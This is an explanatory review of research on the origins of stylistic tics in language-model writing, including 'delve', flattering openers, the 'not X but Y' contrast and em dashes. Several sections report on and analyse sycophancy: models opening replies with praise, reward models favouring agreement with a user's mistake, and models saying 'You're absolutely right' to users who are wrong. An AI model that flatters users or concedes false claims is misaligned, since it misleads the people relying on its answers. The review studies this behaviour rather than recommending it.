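Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers whom AI companies hire. They excluded almost half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, and kept 4,039 ratings. The raters chose the high-scoring abstract over the low-scoring one 52.4 per cent of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as a highly significant preference (*p* < 0.01).

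That significance test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although they concern only 30 pairs of abstracts. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between pairs and between raters. It gives the same preference, 0.524, with a *z* value of 33.2, but that value measures the distance from zero, and raters choosing at random would score 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, short of the usual threshold for significance. The preference is in the direction that Juzek and Ward expected, but a different set of 30 pairs might not show it.

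A preference of 52.4 per cent would be large enough to matter if it is real, because the amplification formula with β at 0.1 turns it into a 2.6-fold increase in odds. But the raters chose between abstracts that differed in many words, so the preference for any single word was probably smaller. The high-scoring abstracts may also have differed in sentence structure or another quality that raters liked. Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and found no clear pattern, though they don't rule them out.

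The result for "nuanced" fits the rater explanation least well. The word had the largest increase of any, yet raters chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent otherwise. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", had become a giveaway. The experiment couldn't test "delve", because they had removed every abstract containing any of the original 21 focal words. Their only direct evidence on "delve" is still the earlier study, in which raters disliked the word.

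Juzek and Ward offer several reasons why raters might still like such words. Almost all of the 21 focal words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so their taste may be a generation ahead of their critics'. Alternatively, raters who have to skim an unfamiliar text may treat sophisticated vocabulary as a sign of quality because it is quicker to assess than the content. Working conditions would then matter, and the Reuters Institute notes that the experiment's participants earned $15 an hour, whereas AI companies have paid less than $2 an hour for such work. The experiment also excluded participants who read too fast. If hurried reading makes these words attractive, the exclusions removed the people most likely to show the effect.

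### Grammar and register

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs write like humans?* that the grammar of tuned models did not stay close to that of base models. It should have if raters or example answers had promoted only a handful of impressive words. The researchers gave six models the first 500 words or so of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and had them write the next 500. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 at two sizes. The researchers then counted 66 features of grammar and style that the linguist Douglas Biber had developed for comparing kinds of writing.

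The tuned models used present participial clauses, such as the second half of "the board delayed the vote, citing rising costs", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, nouns like "reduction" formed from verbs or adjectives, one and a half to two times as often. The base Llama models were much closer to the human rates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did, while the base models' vocabulary was the closest to people's. Reinhart and colleagues infer that instruction tuning, by which they mean all the training between the base and Instruct models, introduces the bias.

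Their results make it less likely that "delve" spread only because of a preference for the word itself. Tuning seems to push models towards a dense, noun-heavy style, and some of the favoured words may come with that style. A general preference for formal answers could then have spread "intricate", much as a preference for friendly ones could spread "Great question". This would also help explain why Juzek and Ward found such weak preferences when they varied mainly the vocabulary.

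But some habits of style were already there before tuning. All four Llama 3 models, base and Instruct, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than people did and used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. The GPT-4o models did the opposite in both cases. A habit that a base model shares with its tuned version can't have started with tuning, so tuning may explain the overused vocabulary without explaining everything that distinguishes a model's prose. Reinhart and colleagues also warn against reading too much into word counts. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, mostly because it repeated the name 308 times in a single document.

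*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing in news writing. It compared opening paragraphs that base models from 2023 and tuned models from 2025 wrote for *New York Times* headlines, using a formal grammar of English to classify every construction and word type. The tuned models' writing was less varied in both. About a third of the newspaper's own sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35 to 39 per cent of the base models' sentences and 1 to 4 per cent of the tuned models'. The word types are grammatical categories, such as transitive verbs that take a noun phrase, so the lower variety doesn't by itself mean that the models repeated the same words.

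Most of the 2025 models also came from different families than the 2023 models or were much larger, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of tuning. The closest match is between two versions of Mistral 7B, where short sentences fell from 38 to 4 per cent. Even these were prompted differently: Gude and colleagues told the tuned model to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of several sentences, while the base model only had to continue from the headline and the paragraph's first three words.

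Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that an instruction of that kind can change a model's style considerably. They had 16 models continue samples of British English and compared the results with the human continuations on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative a text is. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, came closest overall. It differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on a dimension where most models relied too heavily on explicit references. The researchers say it was the last model in their comparison whose training text certainly included no other model's writing.

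They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023, instead of a short request to continue the text in the same style. The model's output then resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own earlier output, although no training took place between the two runs. Milička and colleagues, like Gude and colleagues and Reinhart and colleagues, gave instructions to the tuned models and bare text to the base models, so some of the difference they found may come from the instructions. Juzek and Ward's comparison of the two Llama 3.2 models doesn't have this problem, because both models received the same prompt.

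## Where do stock openers such as "Great question" come from?

Juzek and Ward could give a base model and a tuned model the same half-finished abstract because both can continue a document. "Great question" needs a different test because it opens a reply, and a base model only continues the text from where the prompt stops. Fine-tuning teaches a model that a marker ends the user's turn and begins its own, and the example answers show how such turns usually begin. Post-training is therefore an obvious possible source of any opener. But people were calling questions great long before chat models existed, so the wording could still come from pretraining.

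### The first word of a turn

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an opener is a product. If each word is one token,

P("Great question") = P("Great") × P("question" after "Great").

Suppose, for illustration, that a base model starts one answer in 1,000 with "Great" and follows it with "question" 60 per cent of the time. "Great question" then opens 0.06 per cent of its answers. If fine-tuning makes the model start 10 per cent of answers with "Great" and changes nothing else, the phrase opens 6 per cent of them. It is now a hundred times as common, even though the model had already learned in pretraining that "question" is likely to follow "Great".

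SFT is well suited to changing that first probability. The first word of every example answer follows the same marker, so a model can learn a default opening from all the examples together. The wording in the middle of an answer depends largely on the subject, which varies widely across the examples. Preference training can then build on the default opening.

### Where base and tuned models differ most

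Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that tuning narrows a model's choices most at the start of its output. They measured this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is, calculated as *e* raised to the power of the average entropy per token. Tuning lowered the branching factor by two to five times overall and by up to ten times at the start, where it fell from 12 to 1.2 in one case.

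A branching factor of 1.2 is roughly what a model has when only two tokens are possible and one of them has a probability of 95 per cent. The difference compounds with each token, so a five-token opening has about 250,000 equally likely versions at a branching factor of 12 and about 2.5 at a branching factor of 1.2.

Some of this gap may come from the prompts, because Yang and colleagues used the official chat format for the tuned models. A low branching factor at the start of a reply also doesn't necessarily indicate a tic, because it measures how similar a model's replies to one prompt are, whereas a stock opener has to recur across prompts. A model that always began with the answer, such as "Paris" for one question and "Photosynthesis" for another, would have a branching factor near 1 but no stock opener.

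Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring a default response with prompts made of random characters. On these, the base models' branching factor was about ten times that of the tuned models, the largest ratio for any task. Such prompts have no subject to determine the first word, so the tuned models were probably giving a standard response, though the branching factor doesn't show its wording.

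In most cases, the branching factor also fell as the text went on, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the text a model had already written with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. The narrowing during generation therefore seems to come from the model conditioning on its own output, while tuning lowers the starting point.

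Yang and colleagues suspect that tuning mostly steers a model towards words, such as "Sure", that the base model already continued in a narrow range of ways. This builds on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that tuning mainly teaches a model which of its existing formats to use with people. It also builds on attempts to get assistant-like answers from base models without further training, including Lin and colleagues' *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023).

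To test this explanation, the researchers had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. In the invented example, the Instruct model would supply "Great" and the base model would supply "question". The result supports the explanation of what follows an opener, but it doesn't explain why a tuned model chooses the opener, because in this experiment another tuned model chose it.

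Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor after different training stages of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. SFT lowered it more than DPO did in the 7B model, but DPO lowered it more in the 13B model. The models were writing whole stories, so we can't tell from these results which stage is responsible for how a chat reply begins.

### Telling models apart by their first word

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined the wording itself in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They collected 11,000 texts from each of several models, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each to recognise which model had written a text, and tested it on the rest. The classifier was right 97.1 per cent of the time for five commercial chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. They repeated the test with the tuned and base versions of four open models from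 the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families.

| Classifier accuracy | Five commercial models | Four tuned open models | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |

Given only the first token of each reply, the classifier still correctly identified about half the replies from the commercial models and about half from the tuned open models. For the commercial models, that is almost two-fifths of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

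The 87.3 per cent figure for base models means that pretraining alone leaves recognisable differences between models. It isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the tuned models replied to prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat dialogues, while the base models continued extracts from web pages. A base model's first token in this test is the next word of a web page, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning on openers.

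Most of the openers that identified the commercial models were ways to start on a request. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly" or "Below is", and Claude with "According to the text" or "Based on the text". Other common first words, such as "Step" and "Introduction", look like the start of a heading or a list. The first-token result is therefore direct evidence that chat models have characteristic openings, but it does not measure praise.

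In an experiment that bears more directly on the question of origin, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues from UltraChat. Although the two models had different pretraining, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

This also limits how different their openers could have been. Suppose one model used an opener in 30 per cent of its replies and the other in 5 per cent. A rule that attributed replies with the opener to the first model and all others to the second would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. The trained classifier was less accurate than that, even though it could easily have learned the rule. In general, the rule's accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the gap between the two rates, so the models' rates for any one opener probably differed by less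 than about 20 percentage points. The example answers seem to have outweighed whatever openings the two base models would otherwise have tended to use.

The experiment shows that SFT can set a model's style, but not that it set the style of any particular commercial model. Sun and colleagues call it an open question how training produces these idiosyncrasies.

### Openers in eight deployed models

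*The Rise of Verbal Tics in Large Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) counted praise in the replies of eight commercial models. Each model received 10,000 prompts in English and Chinese, covering ten kinds of task from translation to emotional support. "Absolutely!" and "That's a great question!" were the most frequent English tics across the models, and "This is a really great question" was among the most frequent in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 567 flattering openers per 1,000 Chinese replies, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro produced 423.

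To rank the models, Wu and colleagues combined four measurements into an index:

0.3 × tic rate + 0.2 × (1 − lexical diversity) + 0.3 × sycophancy score + 0.2 × repetition rate.

The tic rate is the share of replies with at least one tic, which Wu and colleagues detected mainly with dictionaries of more than 200 English and 150 Chinese phrases. The sycophancy score reflects how common flattering openers and formulaic sympathy are. An opener like "Great question" therefore directly raises two of the index's four terms, while "delve" doesn't affect the sycophancy score. They chose the weights that best matched human judgements of 500 replies, so the index can't serve as an independent check on those judgements.

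| Model | Tic index | Sycophancy index | Perceived sycophancy (1–5) | Annoyance (1–5) | Helpfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.590 | 0.634 | 4.56 | 3.67 | 4.12 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 0.467 | 0.523 | 3.89 | 3.12 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.411 | 0.456 | 3.67 | 2.89 | 4.23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.406 | 0.467 | 3.45 | 2.67 | 4.23 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 0.390 | 0.423 | 3.34 | 2.89 | 3.98 |
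| Grok 4.2 | 0.329 | 0.378 | 3.12 | 2.45 | 4.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 2.34 | 1.78 | 4.45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 2.67 | 2.01 | 4.34 |

*The last three columns are average ratings by 120 people.*

The categories make it hard to get a single total for openers. "Absolutely!" counts as a flattering opener at the start of a reply but is also on the list of emphatic affirmations, alongside "Certainly!" and "Exactly!", which often open replies too. Wu and colleagues looked for over-represented phrases by comparing the replies with sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, which is a poor match because Wikipedia articles aren't replies. The first lines of people's answers to questions would be a fairer comparison. Wu and colleagues have released their prompts, dictionary and code but not the raw replies, so nobody else can recount the phrases.

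Wu and colleagues argue that RLHF teaches models to flatter because raters mistake agreeableness for quality. Their data can't show whether this is true, because they tested only finished models, with no base version or intermediate checkpoint for comparison. They attribute the higher sycophancy scores in Chinese, 5.2 per cent higher on average, to cultural norms in the training data, a different explanation that they also didn't test.

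An opener's frequency in a finished model does not show how much of it came from SFT and how much from raters' preferences. Gemini's Chinese openers, for example, appear in about 57 per cent of replies if no reply contains more than one. Under the amplification formula with β at 0.1, an opener that SFT had left at 1 per cent would reach that level if raters chose answers containing it 62 per cent of the time. If SFT had left it at 10 per cent, a preference of 56 per cent would be enough. If SFT had already brought it to 57 per cent, the raters could have been indifferent to it.

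### Would raters reward "Great question"?

A minimal pair, two answers that differ only in the feature being tested, would test the preference directly. Such a pair is easy to make for "Great question" because the opener can usually be added to an existing answer without changing anything else. Broader features, such as vagueness, are harder to isolate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a model rewrite an answer to be more general, then rewrite that version to be more specific at about the same length. Comparing the two rewritten versions reduces the risk that a preference for one of them is really a preference for longer answers or for the rewriting model's style.

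Anyone building a pair of answers that differ in flattery has to specify which kind. An answer can praise the question, praise the user's plan, or agree with something false, and a judge might like one of these and not the others. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. That is evidence about what an answer claims. "Great question" can introduce a correction as easily as an agreement, so a reward for endorsing mistakes needn't make the opener more common.

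The people in Wu and colleagues' survey didn't seem to enjoy flattery. Each person rated 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. They found Gemini the most sycophantic, the most annoying and the least natural. Perceived sycophancy was not clearly related to helpfulness. The correlation between their averages across the eight models was about −0.39, which could easily be chance with so few models.

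This counts against the claim that raters simply like being flattered, but it doesn't refute it. The models differed in much more than their openers, and asking about sycophancy in a questionnaire encourages people to look for it. The raters may also have come to associate praise with chatbots by March 2026, when Wu and colleagues collected the replies, just as some of Juzek and Ward's raters may have come to associate "delve" with them.

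If raters liked friendly answers in general, training on full answers would make openers such as "Great question" more common even if the opener alone had almost no effect on ratings. So if two answers that are identical except for the opener get similar ratings, that is evidence against a preference for those words, but not against human feedback as the cause.

### "You're absolutely right"

"You're absolutely right" differs from "Great question" because it is a claim about the user's last message. It is a good reply to someone who has found a mistake, but it becomes a tic when the model says it to everyone who objects, including people who are wrong.

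A sensible reward could teach a model to agree with mistaken users if the model often can't tell who is right. Suppose that users who object are right 80 per cent of the time, and that raters prefer agreement 55 per cent of the time when the user is right and disagreement 55 per cent of the time when the user is wrong. The reward gap for agreeing is then +0.20 when the user is right and −0.20 when the user is wrong. A model that could distinguish the two cases would learn to agree only in the first. A model that can't must use a single rate for both, and the average gap is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by 3.3, so a rate of 10 per cent rises to 27 per cent, even with mistaken users, where the raters preferred disagreement.

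The example assumes that "You're absolutely right" accompanies agreement, but raters need not like the phrase itself. SFT could have the same effect. If most objections in the training conversations are justified, most of the answers will concede, and a model that imitates them will learn to concede by default.

"You're absolutely right" also depends on there being an earlier answer to object to, so single prompts measure it poorly. Wu and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations and found that the overall tic rate rose by about 110 per cent from the first turn to the last. Since no training took place during those conversations, part of what users notice in a long chat may come from the model conditioning on its own earlier replies, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where a model's own text narrowed its later choices. This conditioning might make an existing habit worse, but it would not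 explain why the model uses the phrase the first time.

### Interviews, forums and customer service

People often use these phrases themselves. Interview guests call a question great while they think of an answer, forum users concede a point with "you're absolutely right", and customer service staff say they completely understand your concern. All of this can end up in pretraining text, so a base model could plausibly have learned both the phrases and the situations in which people use them.

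The survey's figures are consistent with that. Sycophancy scores averaged 0.68 on prompts with an emotional appeal and 0.61 on prompts that sought praise, compared with 0.20 on technical questions. People are also more likely to offer warmth to someone who is upset than to someone with a programming problem. But the raters and whoever wrote the example answers would presumably have followed the same conventions, so the pattern could also come from post-training.

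Pretraining explains less well why models differ so much. Sun and colleagues point out that developers' training sets overlap heavily, yet their models begin replies in recognisably different ways. In the survey, Gemini's sycophancy index was more than twice DeepSeek's. Forums and interviews that every developer uses can't account for that gap on their own. Differences in how developers select web pages might contribute, since base models are also distinguishable. But Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that training on example answers can override much of pretraining's influence.

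A base model that opens with "Great question" may have learned it from chatbots rather than from people. OLMo 3's late pretraining included example chat answers from Tülu 3, and recent web pages can contain replies copied from chatbots. A search of OLMo 3's published training text could compare how often the opener appears in human answers and in machine-written ones.

None of these studies tracks a single opener from a base checkpoint to the finished model, so they can't connect the phrase's presence in the training text with its later frequency. Parikh's one-word answers come closest, because the first word is the whole reply. But a one-word limit, as when the model is asked to name a tree, leaves no room for an opener such as "Great question".

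## Where do "it's not X, it's Y" and the em dash come from?

Unlike the openers, "not X, but Y" has a study that follows its wording from base models into later training. Peng and colleagues examined the Mandarin form, *bushi X, ershi Y*, which Chinese readers complain about chiefly because X is often something nobody had suggested. The em dash is much easier to count because it is a single character, but the evidence about its origin is weaker.

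### When an answer needs a contrast

Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and compared the answers with text written by people.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Multiple of the human rate | Answers with at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 | 32% |
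| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 | 12% |
| People | 0.94 | 1 | not reported |

The human rate is based on only 38 uses in about 400,000 characters of text such as forum answers, exam answers and student essays. With so few uses, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 52, but even 52 would leave GLM at nearly twice the human rate. A bigger worry is that the people weren't answering the same prompts as the models. If the models' prompts contained more misconceptions, some of the gap would come from legitimate corrections.

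To judge whether the contrasts were needed, the researchers sorted 307 of the models' uses with a decision tree. The tree first checks whether the sentence is defective, for example because it is false or attributes to someone a view they don't hold. If it isn't, the tree checks whether the sentence really replaces X with Y, whether the context gives a reason to reject X, and whether rejecting X tells the reader anything new. A use that passes all of these tests is "substantive", and one that fails any of them is "optional". In their example, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is substantive if the user has said that upgrading the CPU didn't help, and optional if the CPU hasn't come up or the answer has already ruled it out.

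By this test, 52.8 per cent of the models' uses were optional, compared with 33.3 per cent of 33 human uses. With so few human uses, the true human share could be from about 20 to 50 per cent. The labels are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people reviewed those labels, but nobody reviewed the automated labels for the human uses. When two annotators with a background in linguistics labelled 100 cases independently, they agreed on 77, and they would have agreed on about half by chance.

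Taken at face value, the figures suggest that models overproduce both kinds of contrast. If the pooled shares hold for every model, the five models made substantive contrasts about two to seven times as often as people did, and optional ones about four to fifteen times as often. A tendency to add optional contrasts would not explain the extra substantive ones, which may reflect the difference in prompts.

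The optional contrasts also tended to come later in an answer. The median substantive contrast came about a third of the way through, while the median contrast that repeated a settled point came 86 per cent of the way through. A third of these repetitions followed a summarising phrase. Some of the excess may therefore come from the habit of ending with a summary, and a model that learned to stop sooner would use fewer contrasts even if its wording didn't otherwise change.

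### What reward models and judges prefer

To test whether reward models favour the construction, Peng and colleagues edited the commercial models' answers. One edit reversed the contrast to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Five public reward models then scored every version. Where the construction was optional, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias scored the original above the reversed version in 68.3 to 76.8 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. ArmoRM favoured the original less strongly, and InternLM2 favoured the reversed version.

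The researchers also looked at pairs in which another model gave both versions the same marks for general quality. FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias still favoured the original in 73.1 to 78.3 per cent of non-tied comparisons, though there were only 41 to 52 of these for each.

Both versions in these pairs contain a contrast, so the result is weak evidence about why models make contrasts. The edit that kept only Y is more relevant. In the quality-matched pairs, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM scored the original above the shortened version in 68 to 69 per cent of non-tied comparisons. OffsetBias and InternLM2 did so in 53 to 54 per cent, which is close to no preference. But deleting X also removes information, and that information may have raised the original's score.

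The design may favour the original for another reason. Every comparison started from a sentence a model had written as "not X, but Y", and the next sentence would often carry on from Y. Reversing the order puts X last and can break that link. To check this, researchers could start from sentences that models wrote as "Y, not X" and reverse those.

The team also had two language models judge the versions, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 a weak preference for the original. When the context gave no reason for the contrast, the original averaged 0.630 against the version with only Y from Claude Sonnet 5.5, about halfway to a weak preference, and 0.519 from GPT-6.1 Sol. Neither model scored the original higher when the context called for the contrast.

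One answer in the test said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was "not because he finally won", and then gave a grander reason, although nobody had suggested that winning was the only reason. The Claude judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it to the reversed version because it read smoothly and passionately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also labeled which contrasts were needed and which weren't. So the model can apply the distinction when led through the decision tree, but its preferences didn't reflect it when it compared whole answers. Errors in the labels may have hidden a small difference, but probably not a large one.

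Training with a judge like this could make contrasts more common whether or not they were needed. This agrees with the earlier finding that reward models favour "rather than" clauses, but the reward models and judges used to train commercial models are mostly unknown.

### Small rises in open models

To measure the effect of training, Peng and colleagues gave the same prompts to 12 checkpoints, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five open model families. The base models received the prompts in a plain question-and-answer format. The table shows how much each training stage changed the number of uses per 10,000 characters, this time counting punctuation and spaces as well as Chinese characters.

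| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint |

The construction became more common in all seven comparisons, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent. The SFT results are weaker evidence than this suggests. DeepSeekMath's increase is one extra use in about 650,000 characters, and Tülu 3's is one in about 530,000. OLMo 2's increase becomes a decrease if unfinished answers are excluded. Much of MiMo's rate comes from repetition within a few answers. The two DPO increases are better evidence because they are larger than most of the SFT ones and come from models that had already learned to answer questions.

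The researchers also searched two public collections of preference pairs. In both, the construction was more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, but it was extremely rare in either, probably because little of the text is Chinese.

| Preference data | Pairs | Preferred answers with the construction | Rejected answers with the construction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
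| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 | +14.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 | +26.5% |

A difference of 11 answers in Tülu 3 could easily be chance. The raw difference in OLMo 2 is harder to attribute to chance, but the two collections share most of their prompts, so OLMo 2 doesn't provide independent confirmation. Preferred answers may also contain more contrasts because they are longer or include more Chinese. After adjusting for both, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding the construction in a preferred answer were 0.95 times those for a rejected answer in Tülu 3 and 1.04 times in OLMo 2. Both estimates are compatible with no difference.

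Tülu 3 probably didn't learn the construction directly from the pairs, because so few contained it. DPO may have reinforced some broader quality, such as emphatic or explanatory prose, that tends to include contrasts. The model could also have learned a preference for the construction in English and carried it over to Mandarin. The researchers tested neither explanation.

These models also don't obviously have the tic. Ten of the twelve checkpoints used the construction less often than people do, and the highest rate was 1.41 per 10,000 Chinese characters, well below GLM's 2.38. On the measure that counts all characters, OLMo 2's rate rose by about 0.2 over both stages together, while the commercial models' rates range from 1.10 to 3.13.

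The open models therefore show the direction of the effect but not the overuse. The commercial models are newer and their developers had different data, so the gap could come from stronger preference training, example answers that already contained the construction, or greater fluency in Chinese.

### Explanations for the English form

These studies offer no comparable stage-by-stage evidence for the English construction, although its overuse is well attested. *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious* (Oremus, 2026), an article in *The Atlantic*, cites an estimate that "not just X but Y" sentences are three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. The estimate comes from Pangram, which makes AI-detection software. Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager at OpenAI, told Oremus that ChatGPT uses such contrasts too often and that the company is trying to broaden the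 chatbot's range. Il Post's *Perché i chatbot sono fissati con* (2026) describes the same habit in chatbots' Italian.

However, an average can hide large differences between genres. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint that found early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others.

The simplest explanation Oremus collected is that people write this way. He quotes Shakespeare, the football coach Vince Lombardi and a frozen pizza advertisement. Il Post adds that contrasts suit the terse, memorable style popular on the internet, and quotes the linguist Beatrice Cristalli, who thinks they catch readers' attention by surprising them. This explains how a base model could learn the construction, but human writing alone can't explain a rate three times the human one.

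Tuhin Chakrabarty, who studies AI writing at Stony Brook University, told Oremus that raters may have given high marks to answers containing the construction. A contrast can look like careful thought, because the writer seems to have considered one description and then found a better one. The Mandarin experiments offer some support for this, although they used reward models and AI judges instead of people.

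Several experts suggested a less familiar explanation to Oremus, based on how models choose words. After "This is", a direct description could begin with many different words, none very likely. "Not just" is a safe continuation because it suits almost any subject. The model can then give an obvious description as X, which makes a more striking Y easier to produce.

An invented example shows how this could create a tic even if no rater liked contrasts. Suppose that after "This is", a base model gives "not" a probability of 4 per cent and each of 96 other words 1 per cent. "Not" is the most likely word, though the model seldom picks it. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises its share to 14 per cent, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 73 per cent. Yang and colleagues found that post-training also concentrates probability on fewer words, so it could have a similar effect.

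The Mandarin results suggest this explanation is incomplete. Peng and colleagues ran their open models at a temperature of 0.1 on 725 of the 1,061 prompts, which should have strongly favored a likely first word. The base models still produced fewer contrasts than their tuned versions. English may differ, and the explanation could still hold for models that have learned to sound insightful, since a contrast is an easy way to do that.

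Oremus also describes a feedback loop in which developers train new models on older models' writing and use AI in place of human raters. The loop could help preserve or strengthen the construction, but something else must have made it common to begin with.

### Em dashes in twelve models

Almost all explanations of the em dash's origin are hypotheses, but *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) provides counts of em dashes in model output. Freeburg, an independent researcher, had twelve chat models write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. In a second round, the prompt asked for flowing prose and banned Markdown, the plain-text code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. A separate experiment with four of the models added the instruction "Do not use em dashes."

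| Model | Markdown features, plain request | Em dashes, plain request | Em dashes, Markdown banned | Em dashes, both banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 3.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
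| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |

*Rates per 1,000 words for seven of the twelve models. The last column comes from the separate experiment.*

People differ so much in their use of dashes that it is hard to say which of these models overuse them. Freeburg counted dashes in eight published essays and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is three times the human average but lower than the highest essay's. The experiment didn't include emails or job applications, where readers expect fewer dashes and might still find them excessive.

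### Four dashes from a base model

Freeburg compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what training contributes. The base model wrote four dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the Instruct model wrote none in 9,241 words.

If the two versions used dashes equally often, all four dashes would still appear in the base model's text in about one in 20 experiments. Dashes often come in pairs around an aside, so the four may mark only two asides, which would raise the chance to about one in five. The Instruct model's rate of zero is more reliable than the base model's 0.49, because two Llama Instruct models produced no dashes in about 40,000 more words in the main experiment.

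Four dashes are also too few to estimate the base model's rate precisely. The true rate could be roughly 0.1 to 1.3 per 1,000 words, and clustering would widen that range. Even 1.3 is well below the average in the human essays. So this base model shows no sign of overusing dashes, and Meta's post-training seems to have removed the few it used. Freeburg attributes the removal to RLHF but acknowledges using the term as shorthand for all of post-training.

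Freeburg then argues that OpenAI's training amplified "the same base-level tendency" to 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words. That figure comes from three 5,000-word essays by GPT-4.1. On 1,000-word essays like Llama's, GPT-4.1's rate was 10.62. Using the lower figure is fairer, but it still compares one company's base model with another company's finished model.

OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4.1's base model, and its pretraining text was different from Llama's. If that base model wrote 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words, later training made them about 20 times as common. If it wrote 10, later training hardly changed the rate. We can't tell which happened from Llama's four dashes. Comparing finished models from different developers can show that their complete training recipes lead to different results, but to attribute a tic to a particular stage, we need the same model's base version.

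Freeburg agrees that the best test would use a model family in which training increases dash use, and lists DeepSeek among the developers whose base weights aren't public. But DeepSeek released V3's base model, and V3 uses dashes heavily, so anyone with enough computing power could run this test.

### Older books, Markdown or raters

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests that models learned dashes from digitised books from the nineteenth century, when dashes were especially popular. In 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, he says that models "picked up the stylistic habits of these classic literature texts", which look out of place in emails and job applications.

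Older books could supply many examples, but, as with "delve" in medical abstracts, that doesn't explain why the habit would carry over to a model's emails. Books are also only part of the training text. According to McGill University, web crawls provided over 60 per cent of it for early models such as GPT-3. Goedecke's explanation therefore seems incomplete unless post-training also makes the assistant's default style more bookish.

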